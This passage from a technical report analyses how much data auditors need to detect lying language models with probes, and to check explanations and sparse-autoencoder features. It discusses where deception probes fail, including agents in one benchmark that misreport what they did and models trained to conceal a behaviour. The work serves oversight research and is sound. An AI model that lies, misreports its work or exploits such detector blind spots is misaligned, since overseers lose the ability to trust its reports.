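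These values depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When the team chose substitutes only for their closeness to the query, the classifier scored them near zero, and access to the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. The study may also underestimate how much hidden layers help, because the detector compared neurons across separately trained networks without matching them first.

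Neither experiment varied the number of reference models. "One query" in the second task means one query to each of about 1,050 references, so the curves don't show what an auditor with five references could achieve.

### Lies in four language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and lying replies by language models. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector reads the question and the reply but not the system prompt. With more access, it also receives a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words, and with further access, activations from the hidden layers.

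The table gives average AUROCs for detectors with 30,000 parameters per block. "One layer" is the hidden layer 97% of the way through the model.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma, 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
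| Qwen, 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer reduces the number of transcripts needed, by a factor that differs between models. For Mistral, 180 transcripts with the layer gave 0.884, about the same as 3,000 without it, a factor of about 17. The factor was about 30 for Gemma and more than 30 for Llama and Qwen. How much more is unknown, because the experiment didn't include a larger set of transcripts without internals (own calculations).

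Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, although Mistral continued to benefit from them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural detectors on the same inputs. Extracting the activations took 2.4 GPU-hours for all four models, compared with 458 for training the detectors.

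However, the comparison gives the auditor without access to the model's internals a weak method. That auditor's detector received the text as a random mixture of word frequencies and couldn't look anything up. In this dataset, every lie is a wrong answer to a question the model can answer correctly. For example, one reply described Bishkek as a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. An auditor with an encyclopedia could identify most of these lies from the text alone, so access to the hidden layer would help far less.

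The hidden-layer activations may also reflect the instruction to deceive, and not only the lying, because the team extracted them by running each transcript through the model with its system prompt included. Comparing lies only with honest answers that the model gave despite such an instruction would help separate the effect of lying from that of the instruction.

The 3,000 transcripts cover only about 300 to 330 statements, so the data are less varied than the number of transcripts suggests. The study's confidence intervals account for redrawing these statements but not for choosing different language models. With text alone, 3,000 transcripts and 2,000 parameters, the average AUROC ranged from 0.777 for Mistral to 0.914 for Gemma. The standard deviation between the four models was 0.058, about five times the 0.012 from redrawing the data (own calculation). A rule about access that suits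 one model could therefore be wrong for another.

### The best of 64 runs

The contour plots are more optimistic than the table because they show the best test-set score from 64 runs of each combination (eight draws of the data times eight random starting points for the detector). An auditor of an unknown model has no labelled test set with which to pick the best detector.

If the runs were independent and normally distributed, the best of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average (own calculation). Using the best run therefore inflates scores most for the combinations whose results vary most between runs. For Mistral with text alone and 560 transcripts, the best run scored 0.760 and the average was 0.712. With 3,000 transcripts, full access raised Mistral's average score by 0.206 and its best score by 0.187, so the plots slightly understate the value of access.

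### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same detectors, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The table shows the results by model, with a dash where the collection has no data.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | – |
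| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | – |
| Describing itself falsely | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |

Training on more transcripts sometimes lowered the detectors' scores. With full access, the average rose from 0.695 at 100 transcripts to 0.701 at 300, then fell to 0.668 at 3,000. Across all access levels that included hidden layers, scores fell in seven of the 11 combinations of model and test set and rose in four. A plausible reason is that with more examples, the detector learns details specific to the lies in its training set. Larger detectors raised scores by 0.03 on average.

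Wrong labels explain some of the poor results but not all. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used a language model to check the wrong-answer set for Llama. That checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77 (own calculation), well above the 0.492 reported for Llama.

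A probe's signal can even reverse on a type of lie it wasn't trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also tested Mistral on denials of knowledge, using probes trained on other data. Five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, far below chance. A probe trained on these denials, using activations from a follow-up question, scored 0.94 to 0.95. The information was available, but the other probes had learned the wrong pattern. Testing more inputs with one of those probes would only make an auditor more certain to miss the lies.

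Training a probe on several kinds of lie can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama, with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The 0.108 gain is the most that matching could achieve, because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results.

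*Rift* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that a probe trained on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It also reports transfer between model families. This success is compatible with the failures above because translating a lie alters it less than changing the reason for telling it.

### What "1% false alarms" means

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an auditor has to choose one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks and sometimes misreport what they did. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only seven of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold was set for 1% false alarms. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. If scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would imply about 71% detection at 1% false alarms, compared with the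 observed 19% (own calculation).

Even these percentages are generous, because the false-alarm rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest runs, and 5% would flag 56% (own calculation).

In the best-known result for a deception probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold for flagging a reply from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words) in ordinary replies, although the probe judged each reply by its average score. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole replies instead, detection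 in a role-playing test fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reported 86.7% detection in another reproduction.

| Study | What the 1% refers to | Deceptive cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Tokens in ordinary replies | 96% |
| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | 1,000 ordinary replies | 86.7% |
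| Cooney and colleagues | Ordinary replies, scored whole | 73.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neutral turns in agents' runs | 18.9% |

A threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the few highest-scoring sound samples. With 1,000 samples, the auditor sets it at about the tenth-highest score, and a different 1,000 would give a different threshold. The next table shows how far the true false-alarm rate could be from 1% (own calculation).

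| Sound samples | Samples at or above the threshold | 95% range for the true false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2–2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

If the auditor fixes the threshold beforehand, the rule for rare failures applies again, so finding no false alarms in about 300 new sound samples rules out a false-alarm rate above 1%. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 samples (own calculations). These numbers hold only if the samples are independent and of the kind the auditor will later test. For example, a thousand replies to everyday requests don't establish the false-alarm rate for replies about weapons or loan applications.

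The threshold can also fail when the kind of lie changes. Cooney and colleagues calibrated their version of the 2025 probe on ordinary replies and tested it on models trained to conceal a behaviour. The median AUROC was 0.75 for these models, compared with 0.91 for models that were only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, was 0.52 compared with 0.85. If false alarms had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught only 5% of the lies (own calculation).

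### Planning for a defect nobody has labelled

Suppose a model lies in 10% of its replies, and a detector falsely flags 1% of honest ones. The auditor counts the flagged replies and wants 80% power with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest model. If the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.99 means it catches 83% of lies, and the auditor needs 32 replies. At an AUROC of 0.67, it catches 4%, and the auditor needs about 5,800 (own calculations). A sample sized for the familiar kind of lie would therefore be far too small to detect the unfamiliar kind.

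Collecting 5,800 replies might not solve the problem either. The detector would flag 1.34% of the lying model's replies and 1% of a sound model's. But if the auditor had set the threshold on 1,000 honest replies, a sound model's false-alarm rate could easily be 1.34%. To tell whether lies caused the higher rate, the auditor would also need to know the rate in sound models on the same inputs.

The auditor could get a more realistic estimate of power by training on all but one known kind of lie, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each kind. But this covers only the kinds of lie researchers have already collected and labelled. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the examples they need, because it is hard to be confident that a model is being strategically deceptive.

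## When the explanations may be false

In the studies so far, researchers computed the explanations themselves. A company may instead keep its model secret and supply an explanation with each decision. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it declines people with an income below 30,000 euros and debts above 10,000. If the real reason was the applicant's name, the bank has a motive to lie. A consumer group could pool many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions, such as an applicant who got a loan despite meeting both conditions.

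*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions such a group needs. It defines a local explanation for an input x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region around x and g_x is a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions there. In the bank's explanation, the region contains everyone with that combination of income and debt, and the rule is "decline". An anchor is an explanation that predicts the same decision throughout a box-shaped region. Gradient-based explanations correspond to a linear rule in a small ball around x. The results don't cover SHAP because it has no obvious region.

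The local loss is the share of inputs in the region for which the rule is wrong. The explainability loss is the share of explanations whose local loss reaches a threshold γ, which the auditor chooses:

$$L(x) = \Pr[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x], \qquad L_\gamma = \Pr[L(x) \geq \gamma]$$

Here f is the model and x′ is a random input. The locality λ is the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. A company can reduce the loss to zero by shrinking every region to a single applicant, but then its explanations add nothing to the decisions.

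### How many decisions the auditor needs

Suppose a region contains one applicant in 10,000, and the explanation is wrong for 10% of the people in it. The table shows how likely the consumer group is to find a contradiction (own calculation).

| Decisions collected | Expected applicants in the region | Chance of at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 63% |
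| 300,000 | 30 | 95% |

Measuring the loss takes more data than finding one contradiction. To distinguish a local loss of 5% from one of 15%, with a 5% chance of error either way, an auditor needs about 90 applicants in the region, and therefore about 900,000 decisions (own calculation).

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no auditing method can avoid this growth in every case. For any method and almost any distribution of inputs, some model and set of anchors will make the method misjudge the explainability loss at least a third of the time if the number of decisions n is at most

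$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two margins of error the auditor allows, ε₁ around the threshold and ε₂ in the estimated share. For small ε, the amount of data required grows roughly as 1/λ.

A simple auditor achieves the same growth. It takes explanations from one part of the data, checks each against the applicants from the other part who fall in its region, and skips regions with too few applicants. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs about

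$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

decisions. The two bounds agree on 1/λ but are far apart in absolute terms. For a locality of one in 10,000 and margins of 0.02, the constants in the first proof rule out only audits with up to about 44 decisions. The constants in the second give 365 million decisions for a threshold of 10%, even with much wider margins (own calculations). The expected counts in the table are a better guide for planning.

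### Why combining regions doesn't solve the problem

The proof of the lower bound constructs models for which an auditor with only a few applicants per region cannot learn enough, even by combining thousands of regions.

For example, suppose the auditor wants to know the share of regions with a local loss above 18%. At bank A, losses of 5, 15, 25 and 35% are equally common, so the answer is half. At bank B, the losses are 4.2, 20, 20 and 35.8%, so the answer is three quarters. Apart from rounding, the averages of the loss, its square and its cube are the same at both banks. Every pattern of decisions among up to three applicants in a region is therefore equally likely at both, and only regions with four or more applicants can help distinguish them (own example, based on the proof). With smaller margins of error, longer lists of losses can make two banks indistinguishable even when regions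 contain more applicants.

The theorem concerns the share of explanations that are bad, but showing that some are false takes much less data. If the regions don't overlap and each contains one applicant in 10,000, then 775 decisions include about 30 pairs of applicants from the same region. With an average local loss of 10%, at least one pair will reveal a contradiction about 95% of the time. The number of decisions needed grows only as 1/√λ (own calculations). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose not to use the average loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones. A consumer group that only wants to show that the bank's explanations are unreliable doesn't need to tell these cases apart. An applicant who wants to check one particular explanation still needs the larger sample.

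Both kinds of audit become impractical when regions are extremely small. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is one input in 19,683 for 10 dimensions and one in 69 trillion for 30. If all regions were as small as in the 30-dimensional case, finding a contradictory pair would take about 64 million decisions (own calculation). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect heat maps of images to have similarly tiny regions, but they did not measure the regions' size.

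### Truthful explanations can save queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an easier situation, in which the company answers truthfully and the auditor chooses the inputs. The auditor knows the type of model and wants to know whether a feature such as the applicant's sex can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. The rule for rare failures gives the number of pairs needed. In the table, ε is the share of pairs in which the decision changes, and δ is the accepted chance of finding none of them.

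| Model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | About (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear, d features | Counterfactual (nearest input with a different decision) | 1 |
| Linear, d features | Anchor | Proportional to d log(1/ε) |
| Decision tree, V nodes | Path through the tree | Proportional to V |

One counterfactual is enough to check whether a linear model uses an applicant's sex, because the smallest change to the input that alters the decision is parallel to the model's weight vector. If the counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, the weight on sex is zero. Anchors don't help in the worst case, because a company can truthfully return a region that contains only rescaled copies of the input.

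Typical explanations helped much more. On an income dataset, ordinary anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model equally well. The next table gives averages over 1,000 audits of decision trees of depth 15.

| Dataset | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
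| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Every tree in the experiment contained the feature, so these averages show only how quickly the auditor found it. To clear a tree that doesn't use the feature, the auditor would have to see every path, which could take several hundred queries for the credit tree. The audit can also raise false alarms, because it flags a tree as soon as the feature appears in a path, even if both branches of the split on that feature lead to the same decision.

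If the company lies, one false counterfactual is enough to defeat the one-query audit. The auditor can easily check that the decision differs, but for some models it is computationally hard to check that no closer input would also change it. Anchors are easier to verify. If the auditor can draw realistic inputs from inside the region, 184 queries are enough to estimate an anchor's accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence (own calculation), whatever the locality, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for applicants to fall in the region. But if the feature changes the decision in 10% of pairs, about 30 random pairs will probably reveal its effect without any explanations. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the company is likely to lie.

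### Feature scores that fit opposite behaviours

Even a truthful explanation may not answer the auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

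The auditor sees the scores for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near that input, for example that its output rises with income or that it stays flat. Bilodeau and colleagues measure sensitivity, which is power, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. They take the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis, and prove that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

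The guaranteed power can't exceed the worst-case false-alarm rate, so the auditor has no guarantee of doing better than guessing at random.

When a model has a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's score as the output minus the baseline average. Suppose two models use only income, and both have an output of 0.6 for an applicant and an average output of 0.4. Income receives a score of 0.2 in both, even if one model is flat around the applicant's income and the other rises steeply there. The averages can still be equal because the models' outputs can also differ at distant incomes (own example).

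The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The scores are reliable for linear models, which don't meet it.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still work for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The tests used only 20 inputs per dataset and roughly ten features per input. In the test for whether a feature matters, about 40 of these 200 cases would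 be positive, so the detection rate for one network has a margin of error of about 15 points (own calculation). The results rule out high power but not a modest advantage over guessing.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for more kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that the original prediction left possible. A gradient is informative if the auditor knows that the model is linear, but not if the model may have tiny wiggles. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not if the trees can be arbitrarily deep.

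### Testing the model directly

The theorem about complete and linear methods doesn't apply to plain gradients, which can reliably detect whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose evaluating the model at many random points near the input. If the output never changes when the features don't matter, this test raises no false alarms. Its power after n evaluations is

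$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

where p is the number of features varied together, δ is how far they vary, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L limits how fast the output can change. For ten features that vary by 5%, an output change of 1% and L = 1, they report over 90% power with roughly 20,000 evaluations. One feature would take five evaluations and 20 features about 209 million (own calculation). They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that treats the model as a black box can do much better.

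The formula underestimates the number of evaluations needed if the output changes only in a corner of the tested range. The affected region can then be 2^p times smaller, which raises the number for ten features to about 22 million (own calculation). The bank's auditor has a simpler task, because they can test the suspected defect directly by replacing the name in an application and comparing the decisions.

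### What access to the model could change

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model, but they don't specify what kind. An auditor with the model's weights can compute the explanations independently and test as many inputs as needed, so the lower bound for pooled decisions no longer applies. The auditor still needs realistic inputs. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues show in *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) that estimating average decisions within regions can require many samples even when the auditor knows the model completely, because the averages depend on which inputs occur in practice.

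The auditor also has to know that the bank uses the same model for its customers. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a cryptographic solution for companies that want to keep their weights secret. The company commits to one model and attaches to each LIME explanation a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from that model. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof rules out a fabricated explanation but doesn't show that a correctly computed one describes the model well.

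A company can deceive an auditor who has only query access by changing a few answers. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the number of changes needed to pass a fairness audit is proportional to the size of the smallest protected group in the sample. If that group has 50 people, changing five answers can hide a gap of 10 percentage points (own calculation). The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the company from recognising the audit inputs. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends that auditors reserve some checks for factors chosen independently of the explanation. Otherwise, a company could avoid scrutiny of the applicant's name by leaving it out of the explanation.

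These theorems don't limit what an auditor can learn from weights and activations, or guarantee that such access is enough. Goyal and colleagues measured gains from internal access only for particular tasks. The work of Günther and colleagues suggests that if an auditor can prove from the weights that a model's gradient changes slowly, the gradient at one input gives information about the model's behaviour at nearby inputs.

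## Thousands of internal features tested at once

An auditor who has a model's weights can test every internal unit, but with enough units some will look suspicious by chance. Enkhbayar (2025) studied a sparse autoencoder that splits one layer of Pythia-70M into 32,768 features (*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*). Suppose an auditor tests each feature for a link with some property of the text, such as whether a film review is positive. If no feature has such a link, a false-alarm rate of 5% per test produces 32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,640 false findings on average. If 20 features did have a link and the tests caught 16 of them, about 1% of the findings would be real (own calculations).

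### Two error rates and two corrections

The family-wise error rate is the chance of reporting at least one false feature. For m independent tests with a false-alarm rate of α each, it is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At α = 5%, that is 40% for ten tests and practically 100% for 32,768. The Bonferroni correction tests each feature at α/m, so the chances of a false alarm add up to at most α and the family-wise error rate can't exceed α. To keep that rate at or below 5% with 32,768 features, an audit should report a feature only if its p-value is at most about 1.5 in a million.

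The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false features in the list:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false positives, at or below a chosen level q. The auditor sorts the p-values of the m tested features from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than iq/m, where i is its rank, and reports that feature and all those before it. A cut-off at p-value u lets through at most about m·u false positives, so if i features pass, the false share is at most about m·u/i. The rule keeps this at or below q.

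The table applies both corrections at 5% to ten invented p-values. The four missing from the table are above 0.3.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, the auditor would report five features. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the third feature, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth feature's p-value is within its limit.

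If no feature has a real link, every non-empty list is entirely false, and the two error rates are equal. An FDR of 10% then means that up to 10% of such audits report any features. If many links are real, the same FDR allows more false features, up to an average of ten in a list of 100. This can mislead an auditor who is looking for a defect, because harmless features with real links also count as true findings. Suppose the bank's auditor finds 90 features that really respond to names and ten that don't. If the auditor then picks out the five that look most suspicious, all five could be false. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, warn that the expected share of false findings changes when a shorter list is picked from the full one.

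### The price in inputs

With the correction, detecting a single true feature among 32,768 takes only about five times as many inputs as one test, if the test statistic has a normal distribution. As with bias probes, the number of inputs is then proportional to (z₁ + z₂)². With 80% power, z₁ + z₂ is 2.49 for a single one-sided test at 5%. At the corrected threshold of 1.5 in a million, it is 4.67 + 0.84 = 5.51, and (5.51/2.49)² ≈ 4.9.

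Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, calculated the relative increase in sample size from running many two-sided tests in genetics. The increase is slightly smaller than for one-sided tests because a single two-sided test already needs more inputs. The one-sided values below, and the two-sided value for 32,768 tests, were calculated for this report.

| Number of tests | Inputs relative to one test, two-sided | Inputs relative to one test, one-sided |
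|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 32,768 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

The number of inputs needed rises slowly with the number of tests because the tails of the normal distribution shrink so fast that a slightly higher threshold removes most of the extra false alarms. Going from one test to ten requires 70% more inputs, while going from one million to ten million requires only 13% more.

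An auditor needs about 824 sentences to detect one signal with an AUROC of 0.55, and about 4,050 to find a feature with that AUROC among 32,768, slightly fewer than the 4,096 Enkhbayar used. Rare features need more. If half the reviews are positive, a feature that is active only in positive ones must be active in at least 20 reviews to reach a p-value of 1.5 in a million. Such a feature would need about 200,000 reviews if it were active in one out of 10,000 (own calculations).

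With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the number of inputs needed also depends on how many features are real, which the auditor has to guess in advance. If 1,000 of the 32,768 features were real and equally strong, finding 80% of them at an FDR of 5% would take only about 2.4 times as many inputs as a single test (own calculation).

### The price in reference models

A rank test comparing the target's features with those of sound models needs about 655,000 reference models to reach a p-value of 1.5 in a million, whereas 19 are enough for a single score.

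An auditor who assumes a normal distribution can use fewer models, but will detect only very large defects. With five reference models, the modified t-test would require the target's feature to lie about 41 standard deviations above their mean. Even if the auditor knew the spread of sound models exactly and had unlimited inputs, the defect would have to shift a feature by 5.5 between-model standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a single score (own calculations).

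The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure helps only if the defect changes many features. At an FDR of 10%, 99 references are enough if at least 3,277 features exceed every reference, and 999 are enough if at least 328 do (own calculation). With either number of references, a defect that changes five features would go unnoticed. All the models would also have to share one dictionary, because separately trained SAEs have too few features in common.

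The auditor can avoid most of this by giving each model a single score, such as the largest deviation of any feature from its average across all the models. Nineteen reference models are then enough again. But every sound model has some feature that deviates a lot by chance, and the defect has to cause a larger deviation than any of these to be detected.

### Correlated features and shortlists

Many SAE features are active on the same texts, so 32,768 tests amount to fewer independent ones. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. *Genome-wide association mapping of flowering time and northern corn leaf blight*, a study of maize, had the same problem because its 8,244 genetic markers came from only 2,973 stretches of DNA, and it also tried the smaller number in the correction. If SAE features overlapped as much, the auditor could correct for about 11,800 tests,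 but this would reduce the inputs needed only from 4.9 to 4.5 times those for a single test (own calculation).

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee depends on how the tests are correlated. Its proof covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, about 11 for 32,768 features (own calculation).

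A shortlist reduces the number of tests more effectively. Testing 20 features takes about 2.2 times as many inputs as testing one, and a rank test needs 399 references (own calculations). But the auditor must choose the 20 using separate data from the data used to test them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for selecting features and 20% for judging them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks features on one part of its data, retests the best on another part, and then checks by intervention whether they affect the model.

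Splitting the inputs leaves less data for each step. Suppose an auditor has 4.3 times the inputs that one test needs, uses half of them to pick the 20 strongest features, and tests those features on the other half. A real feature has a 66% chance of making the shortlist and then an 80% chance of passing the test, so its overall chance of being found is 53%. Testing all 32,768 features on all the inputs with the Bonferroni correction would find it 69% of the time (own calculation). A shortlist is more useful if it comes from data the auditor already has, or if the second test is slow, as interventions often are.

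When an auditor compares a target model with reference models, retesting the shortlisted features on fresh inputs isn't enough, because a chance difference from the target's training will show up on those inputs too. The auditor would have to choose the shortlist without looking at the target, for example by using models with planted defects.

An auditor can also shorten the list of features using a property unrelated to the label. Van Iterson and colleagues compared filters in simulations of gene studies. Keeping the genes that differed most between the two groups raised the actual FDR above the intended 5%, because that filter used the group labels. In a vaccine study they cite, a filter of this kind expanded a list from 22 genes to 65, but laboratory tests confirmed only 26 of the 33 genes checked. Keeping the genes with the strongest average signal, regardless of group, introduced little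 bias but discarded many real differences and almost always reduced power.

### Dummy features

Enkhbayar used a filter of the second kind, keeping the 512 features with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences. He then applied model-X knockoffs, a method that gives each feature a dummy and reports only the features that predict the label clearly better than their dummies do.

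The dummies must be statistically interchangeable with the originals. If someone swapped any set of features with their dummies, the joint distribution of all the columns would have to stay the same. The dummies must also add no information about the label, which is easy to ensure by building them without looking at the labels. For features with a normal distribution, the program can calculate them as

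$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UL^{\top}, \qquad LL^{\top} = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$$

X holds the centred activations, with one row per sentence and one column per feature, and Σ is their covariance matrix. U is random normal noise, and S is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each dummy differs from its original. If the features are strongly correlated, the entries of S have to be small, so each dummy is almost a copy of its original and real features are hard to detect.

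Next, a logistic regression predicts whether each sentence is positive from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients towards zero. The statistic for feature j is the difference between the sizes of its coefficient and its dummy's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The method reports every feature with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

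$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

With q = 10%, the threshold τ was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features can have been at or below −0.158, since 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is 10.1% (own calculation). This imbalance is good evidence that many of the 129 features carry information about sentiment.

### What the 129 features establish

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it doesn't justify a limit for one list. If the signs of W for useless features are fair coin flips and 11 such features fell at or below −0.158, the number at or above 0.158 would average 12. About once in 18 repetitions, though, it would be 21 or more, which is at least 16% of the list (own calculation). Enkhbayar also drew the dummies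 with one random seed, and another seed could lead to a somewhat different list.

Even the average is only approximate. Enkhbayar writes in one place that the guarantee holds regardless of the features' distribution, but the method requires knowing that distribution, and he uses a normal distribution in its place. SAE features are far from normally distributed. One of the selected features was active in only 5% of inputs, whereas its dummy takes a different non-zero value, sometimes a negative one, in every input. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows how to calculate how much an inaccurate distribution shifts the odds between a feature and its dummy. Other work turns such a measure into a bound on the FDR, which *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) describes as approximate.

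The error may be small here, because the regression depends heavily on variances and correlations, which the normal dummies imitate. An auditor could check this by generating artificial labels from a few chosen features and counting how many other features the method reports.

Enkhbayar also presents an effect size of 1.79 between the W values of selected and rejected features as a sign of clear separation, but the two groups had to differ because the method selected features for their high W. Comparing the top quarter of random numbers from a normal distribution with the rest gives an effect size of about 2.7 by the same formula (own calculation).

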